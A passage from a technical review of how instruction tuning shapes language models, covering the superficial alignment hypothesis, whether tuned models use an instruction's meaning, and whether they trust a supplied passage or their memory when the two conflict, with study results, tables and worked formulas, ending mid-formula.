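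They also tuned models on one narrow task at a time. The poetry data, for example, had 571 requests of the form "Write a poem called X", each followed by the poem. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares two responses to the same prompt, with an adjustment for length. They compared each narrowly tuned model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's data, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

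| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B (%) | Win rate, OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuning on responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuning on school mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuning on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuning on short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuning on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuning on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4 | – |

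The model tuned on poems gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how the US states got their names. The model tuned on mathematics also usually answered questions outside mathematics normally, but it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. Only tuning on chess failed to help, and that model responded to almost everything with a chess game.

The hand-written rules give the clearest view of what was wrong with the base model. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. Another penalises words that the response has already used. The last changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, for instance by making "I", "We" and "Should" less likely, because the base model often used them to start a mistaken refusal. The combined probability of a word w after the text x is

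p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives "The" 0.2, "I" 0.3 and a stray formatting symbol 0.5, and the rules leave "The" alone but multiply the other two by 0.1 and 0.02. The products are 0.2, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.24, gives "The" a probability of 0.83. (The numbers are made up.)

None of the rules depends on what the user asked for, so the connection between the answer and the request must come from the base model. Hewitt and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. The Llama base model gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction for 80.4% of instructions, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model apparently fails to answer requests because it gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response, such as another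 request.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that tuning creates instruction following from nothing, but they leave much unexplained. Even the best shortcut loses more often than it wins, and the rules alone win only about a quarter of the time. A preference between two responses also doesn't measure whether either one obeys the instruction. Most importantly for instructions about sources, the ranking test pairs a correct response with a random one, usually on a different subject. A model can rank a tiramisu recipe above a cover letter because the request mentions tiramisu. The subject doesn't help it choose between "London" and "Paris" when it is told to use or ignore a text, because both answers are equally on topic.

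This may be why FLAN's ablation, in which tuning on inputs without instructions worked much worse than tuning with instructions, seems to support the opposite conclusion. FLAN's data included texts that could go with several tasks, while the requests in AlpacaEval make it clearer what kind of response is suitable.

There is also some doubt about what counts as a base model, because developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure that Meta hadn't done so with Llama 2. They got similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data, but its pretraining text could still contain plenty of questions with answers, as most web text does.

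### Whether more tuning adds ability

All of these experiments rely on people or language models choosing the response they prefer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) that this is a poor way to detect ability. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the mathematics copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's responses in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. A judge can evidently prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a terse correct one. On questions that require several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the copy that was more often correct.

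They also tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data, up to 10,000 examples for some tasks, and found that accuracy follows a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the accuracy by about 1.6, and another tenfold increase would multiply it by the same factor again. The law must fail at some point, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for mathematics, programming and multi-step questions.

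Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the mistakes to find out what the extra data improved. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems.

This shows that learning style from LIMA's examples doesn't make a model good at mathematics, but not that tuning creates mathematical ability. The researchers acknowledge that a tuned model may only have learned to apply its reasoning effectively. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten before tuning and nine out of ten afterwards has become more reliable. To show that tuning creates the ability, researchers would want problems that the tuned model solves but the base model almost never does, whatever the prompt and however many attempts it gets.

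Another of their experiments is more relevant to context because it uses new facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and supplied them, either through further training or in the prompt, to the base model and to a version tuned on multi-step questions. They report that the tuned version was better at using the new facts. However, even before either model had the news, the tuned version scored 32 on direct questions about it and the base model scored 8, although the tuning data contained no news. Some of the tuned version's later advantage may therefore come from better guessing or a better answer format.

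Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance by tuning only the output layer, which turns the network's final vector into word probabilities. This alone made the base model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully tuned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier comparisons of word choices implied.

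People who credit pretraining respond to the power law by arguing that most of the improvement comes early. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, discusses a mathematics dataset on which models kept improving with up to 14.3 million instructions. In the article's interpretation, the vast majority of the gains came at the beginning of training.

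Both sides can be right about their own data, because "superficial" has no agreed threshold. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore replaced it with a quantity. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a model's weights for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

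The program can contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the weights. LIMA and URIAL are then two ways of writing a short program, and their lengths can be compared in bits. No one can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs and treated the lengths of the shortest ones they found as upper limits.

The base version of Olmo 3 32B needed only 4,358 bits of added information, or about 545 bytes, to reach 72.2% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. None of the three base models tested scored above 29.6% without such help. But SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion weights, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same test. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so it would be odd to call such a change superficial.

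Of the evidence here, the comparison of base and tuned models comes closest to measuring what each stage contributes. On IFEval, the test of checkable requirements, no program raised an Olmo 3 7B network with random weights above 26.6%, while the base model reached 68.5% with a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training (all the stages after pretraining), programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Pretraining had made good performance possible, and post-training made it reachable with a much shorter program. Of the three meanings of "source", this mostly supports reliability. Prompts such as URIAL's gave only modest gains across the tasks, so Lin and colleagues' high ratings don't seem to carry over fully to tests with checkable answers.

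The search could not reproduce some of the improvement. SmolLM3's best score on IFEval rose from 49.6% before post-training to 70.5% after it. Post-training may add ability, or a better search might have found the missing points in the base model. The post-training data for both models also included training material for IFEval and GSM8K, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge as a partial explanation for the drop in program length.

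### Whether tuned models use the meaning of an instruction

A model can give the right answer after an instruction without using the instruction's meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by giving models both correct and wrong instructions for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Sanh and colleagues had left this task out of the tuning data for T0. Some prompts described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or put an irrelevant sentence about bonito flakes between the two texts. The researchers scored all the answers as if the model had been asked about inference.

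With no worked examples, the 3-billion-weight T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The larger T0++, tuned on more datasets, did better on average with proper instructions than with any other type. But it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. A model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered yes every time, because all of the texts are grammatical, and would have scored 52.7%.

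T0++ probably relied on the prompt's layout. Two short texts and a yes-or-no question look like an inference problem or a closely related task, whatever the question is. A FLAN model could also have relied on the layout, by using a passage whenever the prompt contained one.

Webson and Pavlick also tested models that had seen between 4 and 256 examples with correct answers. Irrelevant instructions did practically no harm to these models, even GPT-3. These results are weaker evidence, since a sensible reader who sees a dozen answers that contradict an instruction may also decide to go by the answers. Some changes in wording did affect the models. When "yes" had to mean "no" and "no" had to mean "yes", one small model's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower.

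In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned models on task definitions from *Super-NaturalInstructions* after removing everything except the list of permitted answers. For tasks without a list, such as writing a title, they removed the whole definition. A model with 770 million weights tuned this way did almost as well on unseen tasks as one tuned on the full definitions.

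Much of what the model learned from tuning was to choose from the list of permitted answers. Tuning on one example per task raised the share of answers in the permitted format from 27% to 97%. It also raised accuracy on classification tasks from 12.78% to 43%, but picking from the list at random gets 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned a little more than the format.

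The researchers left two worked examples of the task in each prompt, so a model could infer the task from those and had little need for the definition. The experiment shows that models tuned on this kind of data have little need to learn to use a definition, and that a higher test score is poor evidence that they have learned to. It does not rule out that tuned models can use one.

Models tuned on more varied requests depend more on the wording of the instructions. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca 7B, which was tuned on 52,000 instructions that aren't grouped by task. Removing the task definitions at test time lowered its score for overlap with a reference answer from 44.40 to 34.80 on writing tasks. On classification tasks it lost only 3.42 points, perhaps because the list of permitted answers reveals so much about the task.

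Alpaca is from 2023, and we can't work out from these results how often a leading model of 2026 would answer a question about grammar correctly. Tests of checkable requirements provide some indirect evidence about more recent models. To avoid commas in one response and stay under a word limit in the next, a model has to use the words of each request. Tülu 3 8B did well on IFEval, which tests requirements like these, but its much lower score on IFBench suggests that it doesn't follow every kind of instruction equally well.

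Pair accuracy is the equivalent test for instructions about sources. A model that relies on the layout gives the same answer whichever source the user names, so it scores zero even if it can both copy from the text and recall the fact.

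## With no instruction about sources, does a tuned model trust the text or its memory?

When a prompt contains a document and a question but no instruction about sources, whether a tuned model follows the document or its memory depends on the passage, the fact and the rest of the prompt. If a fluent passage is the only evidence in the prompt, tuned models usually give its answer, even when they would have answered differently without it. They answer from memory more often when the passage is incoherent, when the prompt also contains the answer they would give from memory, when the fact is well known, or when the passage sits in a long stretch of other text. Few experiments test the same model before and after tuning, so it is harder to tell how much of this behavior comes from tuning.

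### Swapped names and fluent passages

Early results suggested that models relied on memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) wrote software that finds the answer to a question in a passage and replaces every mention of it with another name. In one example, the software changed a passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. The question was still whom the US fought in the First World War.

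They gave these passages to versions of T5 that they had fine-tuned to answer questions using a retrieved passage, and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered text. The models rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. They returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and in up to 75% after fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They also often gave a third answer, which was usually wrong.

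Longpre and colleagues summarise such results with a memorisation ratio, which leaves out the third answers:

M = o / (o + s)

Here o is the share of original answers and s is the share of substituted ones. A model that gives 62 answers from the context, 30 from memory and 8 others has a memorisation ratio of 30/92, or 33%.

These models had learned a single task, so they weren't instruction-tuned in the sense used here. Much of what they remembered also seems to have come from the fine-tuning data, as the ratios for the Natural Questions model show:

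| Questions in the test | Memorisation ratio (%) |
|---|---|
| From the fine-tuning data | 29.5 |
| New, with an answer that also occurs in the fine-tuning data | 27.1 |
| New, with an answer that does not occur there | 1.5 |
| From NewsQA | 9.3 |

With unfamiliar answers, the model almost never returned to the original. It may not have known many of these answers from memory. A model can answer correctly from a passage without being able to answer on its own, so some of these cases may not have been context-memory conflicts.

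Models also relied more on memory if their fine-tuning passages often lacked the answer, and hardly at all if every passage contained it. This is to be expected, since a model that can't find the answer in the passage can lower its loss only by recalling it. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data reduced the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and checked more carefully what each model would answer from memory. They first had the model answer a question without any context and write a paragraph supporting its answer. Then they gave it that paragraph, asked again, and discarded the question if the answer changed.

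For the false passages, they had ChatGPT write new text supporting a wrong answer. One passage claims that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's website and describes the city's royal palace and museums. An automatic check removed passages that didn't clearly support the wrong answer.

They also tried name swaps on the same models. In one example, they replaced Washington, D.C. with London in a sentence about the US capital but left in a mention of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The models tended to keep their own answers when they saw swapped names and to switch when they saw a newly written passage. Differences between the models of 2021 and 2023 therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, because the way researchers build the passages also matters a great deal.

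Grammar probably isn't the main reason, since graders judged 84% of Longpre and colleagues' swaps to be grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. But a swap changes only the answer, not the clues around it. Xie and colleagues made their swaps in paragraphs that the models had written to defend their own answers, which probably contained many such clues. A model that answers "Washington, D.C." after reading about the Washington Monument is arguably using the text as well as its memory.

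When the prompt had two false passages and none opposing them, the memorisation ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. It reached 44.9% for one small model on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, passages that contradicted common sense, or questions that gave away the answer. For example, a passage about black snow did not change a model's answer, nor did one about a cycling contest at EuroBasket 1953.

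These results measure a model's default behavior imperfectly. The prompt told the models to answer "according to the given information (and your knowledge)", which mentions both sources without ranking them. The models also chose from a list of options, whereas a model answering an open question might report the passage's claim and then dispute it.

### Base models and their tuned versions

None of this shows whether tuning made the models more trusting. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The researchers gave the models the same false facts in two forms. The short form is a false sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of Russia is Tokyo", followed by the same sentence without its last word. The long form adds supporting details, such as a royal palace in Tokyo and a Russian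 government website that lists the city as the capital.

| Model | Short form, base (%) | Short form, tuned (%) | Long form, base (%) | Long form, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The figures are context-following rates on 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. With the short form, the tuned models followed the false sentence less than half as often as their base models. This is surprising if one expects tuning to make a model defer to whatever the user supplies. With the long form, the difference almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma and was much smaller in Qwen.

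Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept short, unsupported claims, but that a coherent passage can still sway their answers. The results fit that conclusion, but the passages differ from the short claims in more than coherence. They repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question and an unfinished answer. To find out whether the supporting details affect the model's answer, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the repetition and the ending the same.

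The short form also leaves some doubt about why the base models followed the text. A base model that sees a sentence and then the beginning of the same sentence tends to complete it the same way, because repeated text usually continues as it did before. It might write "Tokyo" without treating the claim as information about Russia. If tuning makes models less likely to repeat text, the context-following rate would fall even if they relied on the text for information as much as before.

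Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the drop. The researchers describe no test of what the models knew beforehand, but the tuned Gemma gave neither answer on only 48 of 870 prompts, so it must have given the true one on well over half. Some of the change may still come from later training stages rather than instruction tuning.

An older experiment found a similar shift with a different kind of conflict. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google gave models worked examples with the labels reversed. A prompt might contain 16 favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones labelled "positive", followed by a new review. The prompt doesn't mention the reversal, so a model has to infer it from the examples and set aside the usual meanings of the labels.

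The researchers scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. PaLM, a base model, scored as low as 31% on average across six tasks. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, never followed the reversed labels more often than guessing would, at any of three sizes up to 540 billion weights.

When the researchers replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6%. They conclude that tuning made the model better at learning from examples in the prompt, but increased its reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. That reliance shows up only when the examples contradict those meanings.

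Whether a tuned model trusts the text or its memory seems to depend on its tuning data. Flan-PaLM was trained on tasks with ordinary labels, where "positive" always meant positive, so its training never required it to override the word's usual meaning. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes tuning on arbitrary symbols instead of natural labels, which restored the ability to follow reversed labels even though the tuning data contained none. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the tuned InstructGPT family, also mostly followed the examples when their labels were reversed, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5%. The Google researchers couldn't compare it with its base model because they didn't know which model that was.

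In both comparisons, tuned models rely more on memory than base models do when the context contradicts it without explanation. The two tests involve very different skills, however, because repeating "Tokyo" takes only copying, while following reversed labels means inferring a rule from 32 examples.

### One false sentence in a chat

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five larger tuned models through their public interfaces. The 450 questions came from PopQA, which Xie and colleagues also used. In the simplest condition, the user's message contained one false sentence followed by the question. For example, one message stated that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock* (the director was Gus Trikonis) and then asked who directed it. The test included no instruction about sources and no system prompt, the hidden text a developer uses to set up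 a chatbot.

In two more conditions, the prompt also included the model's earlier answer. In the "reminder" condition, the user's message began by quoting that answer ("You said…"). In the "earlier turn" condition, the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own previous reply.

| Model | Correct without context (%) | False sentence alone (%) | With a reminder (%) | With an earlier turn (%) |
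|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

The last three columns give context-following rates. The figures of 96.0% and 84.7% are averages across three equally large groups of questions. Four of the five models followed the lone false sentence in at least 96% of cases, and Llama did so in about 85%. The small tuned models in Pandere and colleagues' experiment did so in only 22% to 37% of cases.

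The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Pandere and colleagues | Jeripity Venkata |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three open models with 3 or 4 billion weights | Five much larger models, three of them closed |
| Prompt | Plain text that stops just before the answer | A chat message that ends with a question |
| Facts | Mostly which sport an athlete plays | Mostly creative works, such as who directed a film |
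| Answer scored | The next 10 tokens at most | A reply to the question |
| Knowledge | No separate test | A test without context, with 40% to 62% correct |

Knowledge can explain only part of the disagreement. The large models answered many PopQA questions wrongly without any context, but with the reminder, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence almost equally often whether its own answer had been right (98.2% of cases) or wrong (98.3%). The difference was also small for Claude and Gemini. Llama was the exception, following the sentence in 56.6% of the cases where it had been right and 83.0% of those where it had been wrong.

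The effect of model size is hard to assess because the evidence conflicts. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Xie and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models relied on memory more than smaller ones when names were swapped. If that pattern applied here, the large chat models should have resisted the false sentence more, not less. But in the experiment with reversed labels, larger base models followed the context better.

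The prompt format seems the most plausible explanation. Pandere and colleagues left out the markers that normally separate the user's message from the model's reply, so they didn't test the tuned models in the format developers train them to use. In a chat, a user who states a fact and immediately asks about it may seem to want that fact back, but there is no such cue in repetitive text without chat markers. The small models did follow the context in the long form, which ends with a question and the start of an answer, but that form also had more evidence and repetition, which could also explain the result.

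Nobody has yet separated these explanations. An experiment to do so could give the small models single false sentences as ordinary chat messages, and give the large open models the unfinished sentences as plain text. It would also need to test both sets of models on the same facts, because a sport may be easier to recall, or to guess, than the director of an obscure film.

Scoring could also have made the rates in the table too high. Jeripity Venkata's software searched each reply for the true and false answers, but the description doesn't cover replies that contained both. The software may have counted a reply as following the context even when it mentioned the false claim and then corrected it.

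### When the model's own answer is in the prompt

The models followed the false sentence less often when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%, and DeepSeek's from 96.0% to 53.4%. A reminder in the user's message had almost no effect on GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat a reminder as information from the user, and that an answer has to appear in the model's own turn to counter the new claim.

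That is a reasonable guess, but in the version with an earlier turn, the user also introduces the false sentence with "New source disagrees," a warning the reminder version lacks. That warning could make a model more careful wherever its own answer appears, so the experiment can't separate the warning's effect from that of the answer's position. DeepSeek's low rate also overstates how much it relies on memory, because it gave neither answer 25.5% of the time.

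When the false sentence followed an earlier turn, the models resisted it more if the fact was well known. The preprint divides the questions into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. Between the least and the most viewed group, context following fell from 95.3% to 71.7% for Claude, from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama. Gemini barely changed, from 96.0% to 94.5%. When the false sentence stood alone, only Llama had a large drop, from 94.7% to 72.0%.

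A regression puts the effect of popularity into a formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β · log(v + 1)

Here p is the probability that the model follows the context, v is the number of page views, and a and β are constants fitted to each model. For Claude, β is −0.391. With natural logarithms, each 2.7-fold increase in page views multiplies the odds of following by e^−0.391, or about 0.68. A rate of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, would fall to about 13 to 1, or 93%. One 2.7-fold increase has a small effect, but the most viewed pages in the sample have thousands of times as many views as the least viewed.

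This single-author preprint has several errors that matter to anyone quoting it. Its safety discussion gives GPT-5.5's context-following rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, but the results table shows 71.0% for well-known facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. The popularity coefficient in a combined regression is −0.918, about twice as strong as in most of the individual models. A switch from natural to base-10 logarithms would explain the difference, but the preprint doesn't mention one.

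The preprint's account of earlier research also needs checking. According to the preprint, Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but that figure is not among their main results. The closest number is 47.5%, the share of answers that were invented in a sample of 40 replies matching neither the original name nor the substitute. The preprint also appears to list Xie and colleagues' paper twice, once under another author's name, and then presents the two entries as contradicting each other.

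Jeripity Venkata's framework is still useful. It separates cases where a document stands alone, cases where the model's own answer is also involved, and cases where the task determines the source. The last category draws on *Task Matters* (2025), which found that the effect of a context-memory conflict depends on how much knowledge the task requires. For documents that stand alone, the preprint attributes the difference between the early studies to coherence, but it didn't test coherence.

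Xie and colleagues had already tested a similar conflict by putting two passages in the prompt, one supporting the model's own answer and one against it. GPT-4 chose its own answer in a little over 60% of cases, and in about 80% for the most popular subjects. The researchers call this confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which chose its own answer in only 43% of cases. That was up from 3.7% when all the evidence was against its answer, but the rise need not show bias, because a reader with no preference would also move towards 50% after seeing one passage for each side.

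Another of their experiments is better evidence of bias. They replaced one of the two passages with a bare statement of its answer and left the other intact. When they shortened the passage for the false answer, ChatGPT chose that answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 56.7%. When they shortened the passage for ChatGPT's own answer, it chose that answer about as often as before (43.9%, compared with 42.7%). A model apparently needs reasons to change its answer but not to keep it. This may also help explain why a short falsehood is less persuasive when the prompt also includes the model's own answer.

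The order of the passages can matter more than which one agrees with the model's memory. Llama 2 7B chose the answer from its memory in 33.3% of cases when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when that passage came last. PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one and order had little effect on GPT-4. In a system that retrieves several documents, position may therefore explain some of what looks like trust or distrust.

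### Long contexts

Most of these tests use a sentence or a paragraph, but a real prompt may hold a whole report. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of surrounding text changes the default. For both Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they selected 300 examples on which the model consistently gave one answer without context. They then added a passage that either agreed or disagreed with that answer, surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

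Both models gave the passage's answer less often when it contradicted their memory, and this gap widened as the context grew, to as much as 10 points for Llama. When the two conflicted, the models also answered from memory more often in longer contexts. The researchers interpret this as a growing reliance on parametric knowledge.

A model may answer from memory more often with long documents because it fails to find the passage among thousands of irrelevant words, not because it relies less on the passages it finds. When the passage agrees with memory, the same failure doesn't show, because recall produces the right answer anyway. The gap between the two conditions would therefore widen even if the model kept relying on the passages it found to the same degree.

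Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They applied STRING, a method that changes how a model represents the distance between words to help it find distant information. The models did better on questions whose answer was in the context, but worse on questions they could already answer from memory when the context was unhelpful, because they now took wrong answers from the irrelevant text. Making the context easier to use reduced the models' reliance on memory without any training on which source to use.

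The study leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can't show how often a long context led to confusion instead of recall. It also tests no base models. We still don't know whether tuning makes a model more or less likely to fall back on memory when given a long document.

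## Why can reliance on the text rise and then fall during tuning?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much their models relied on the context during instruction tuning, as well as before and after it. This reliance rose early in tuning, then fell as the models shifted back towards their parametric knowledge, even though their scores on ordinary tests kept improving. The researchers call this context-parametric inversion.

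### The curve

Goyal and colleagues tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 training steps, they tested the model on context-memory conflicts.

They assembled new conflicts because the existing ones had flaws. Software that swaps names can miss some mentions of the original answer, and most of the fluent passages that Xie and colleagues used had the false answer near the beginning, where it is easy to find. The new tests were:

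- World facts: 400 questions about invented events, with the answers at varied positions in the passage. In one passage, an earthquake destroys much of Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat.
- Biographies: life stories based on 500 real people, with names swapped by a program. In one, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the Mona Lisa.
- Altered quotations: requests such as one for a quote that ends in "heavy" and starts "Absence makes the heart grow". The memorised ending is "fonder".

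The quotation test comes from an older benchmark and includes no document. It measures whether an instruction can override a memorised phrase, so a falling score shows only a failure to follow instructions.

During tuning on TULU, Llama 2 7B's reliance on the context rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on world facts alone and from 40% to 70% on quotations, then declined on both. The same pattern appeared with the other models and datasets.

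Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test in which every passage contains the answer. A developer who watched only SQuAD would miss the problem, because its passages agree with the facts a model learns in pretraining.

The peak often came well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen any example twice, so the later decline isn't ordinary overfitting. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but the decline isn't a side effect of that method either. Tuning all of Llama's weights produced the same curve.

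At 35%, Llama still relied on the context slightly more than before tuning. The rise is also harder to interpret than the fall. The researchers put every question into the tuning dataset's template, which a base model has not learned to use. If a base model responds with another question, it gets no credit, even if it could have taken the answer from the passage. Pandere and colleagues used no such template, and their base models almost always followed long false passages. Their models were newer and their passages different, but much of Llama's early improvement probably came from learning to answer questions in the template.

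The drift towards memory is a bigger problem if users can't reverse it with a sentence in the prompt. Goyal and colleagues added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to prompts for Llama 2 7B and saw a similar drop in reliance on the text. Tuning had therefore changed more than how the model behaves without such an instruction.

### Which training examples cause the fall

The researchers first checked whether the model was learning facts from the tuning data that contradicted the test passages. They used questions about capitals, such as one about France paired with a historical passage in which Lyon is the capital. About 5% of the examples in Alpaca mention a country or a capital. When the researchers removed these examples, reliance on the context still rose and fell much as before, so the model had shifted towards memory even for facts that the tuning never mentioned.

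A lack of practice with supplied text doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Only around 30% of Alpaca's examples include such text, but the fall also occurred when the researchers kept only those examples, and even when they tuned the model on SQuAD, where the answer always appears word for word in the passage.

The rise and fall seem to depend on whether examples need their context. Goyal and colleagues give two nearly identical examples. In one, the context says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The other replaces Emmy with Einstein. A model can't know about Emmy without the text, so the first example is context-critical. It may well know about Einstein from pretraining, which would make the text redundant.

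To sort real training data this way, the researchers used the perplexity of the response without its context:

perplexity = exp(L / n)

L is the loss on the response when the context is missing, and n is the number of words. In a made-up example, a model without the context gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8, and then "Paris" 0.9 but "London" only 0.001. The response "It is Paris" has a perplexity of 1.4, and "It is London" has one of about 14. A low value means the model could have produced the response without reading the context.

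The context can become redundant partway through a long response. Suppose the instruction asks for the five top scorers from a country, and the context names the country. During training, the model predicts each word given the correct earlier words. After the first player's name, it can infer the country from that name and predict the other four without the context.

The researchers then removed the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity. On Alpaca, reliance on the context barely dropped after its peak, and on SQuAD it didn't drop at all.

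This is the best evidence for their explanation, because changing the suspected cause nearly eliminated the effect. The smaller amount of data can't fully explain the result, since the version of Alpaca with only context examples was less than a third of the original size and still produced the fall. The filter is fairly crude, though, because a one-word answer such as "Yes" can be easy to guess even when the passage determines whether it is right. Comparing the loss with and without the context would separate easy answers from redundant contexts. The model tuned on the filtered data also did worse on the standard benchmarks than one tuned on all of Alpaca.

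### Why the fall comes after the rise

If redundant examples cause the fall, they ought to do so from the beginning. Goyal and colleagues explain the delay by looking at the gradient, the quantity that determines how training changes each weight. Examples that the model gets badly wrong contribute more to it. The following numbers are made up:

| Example | Probability of the right answer, early | Loss, early | Probability, later | Loss, later |
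|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy (context-critical) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Einstein (redundant) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

If p is the probability of the right answer, the gradient with respect to that answer's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. Early in training, this is 0.99 for Emmy's example and 0.40 for Einstein's, so Emmy's has about two and a half times the influence. Later the values are 0.03 and 0.25, so Einstein's has about eight times the influence. Training can still reduce the loss on Einstein's example by strengthening the model's use of what it has already learned about him. This reliance on memory carries over to test questions where the passage contradicts what the model learned earlier.

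The researchers proved this argument for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input has three words: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". In training, the right answer is always the context word. At the last word, the head divides its attention between "Bangkok", which supplies the answer from the prompt, and "Thailand", which brings in what the weights store about Thailand.

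In simplified notation, one training example changes the attention on the context by an amount proportional to

g = a_c × a_s × (1 − p) × (u_c − u_s)

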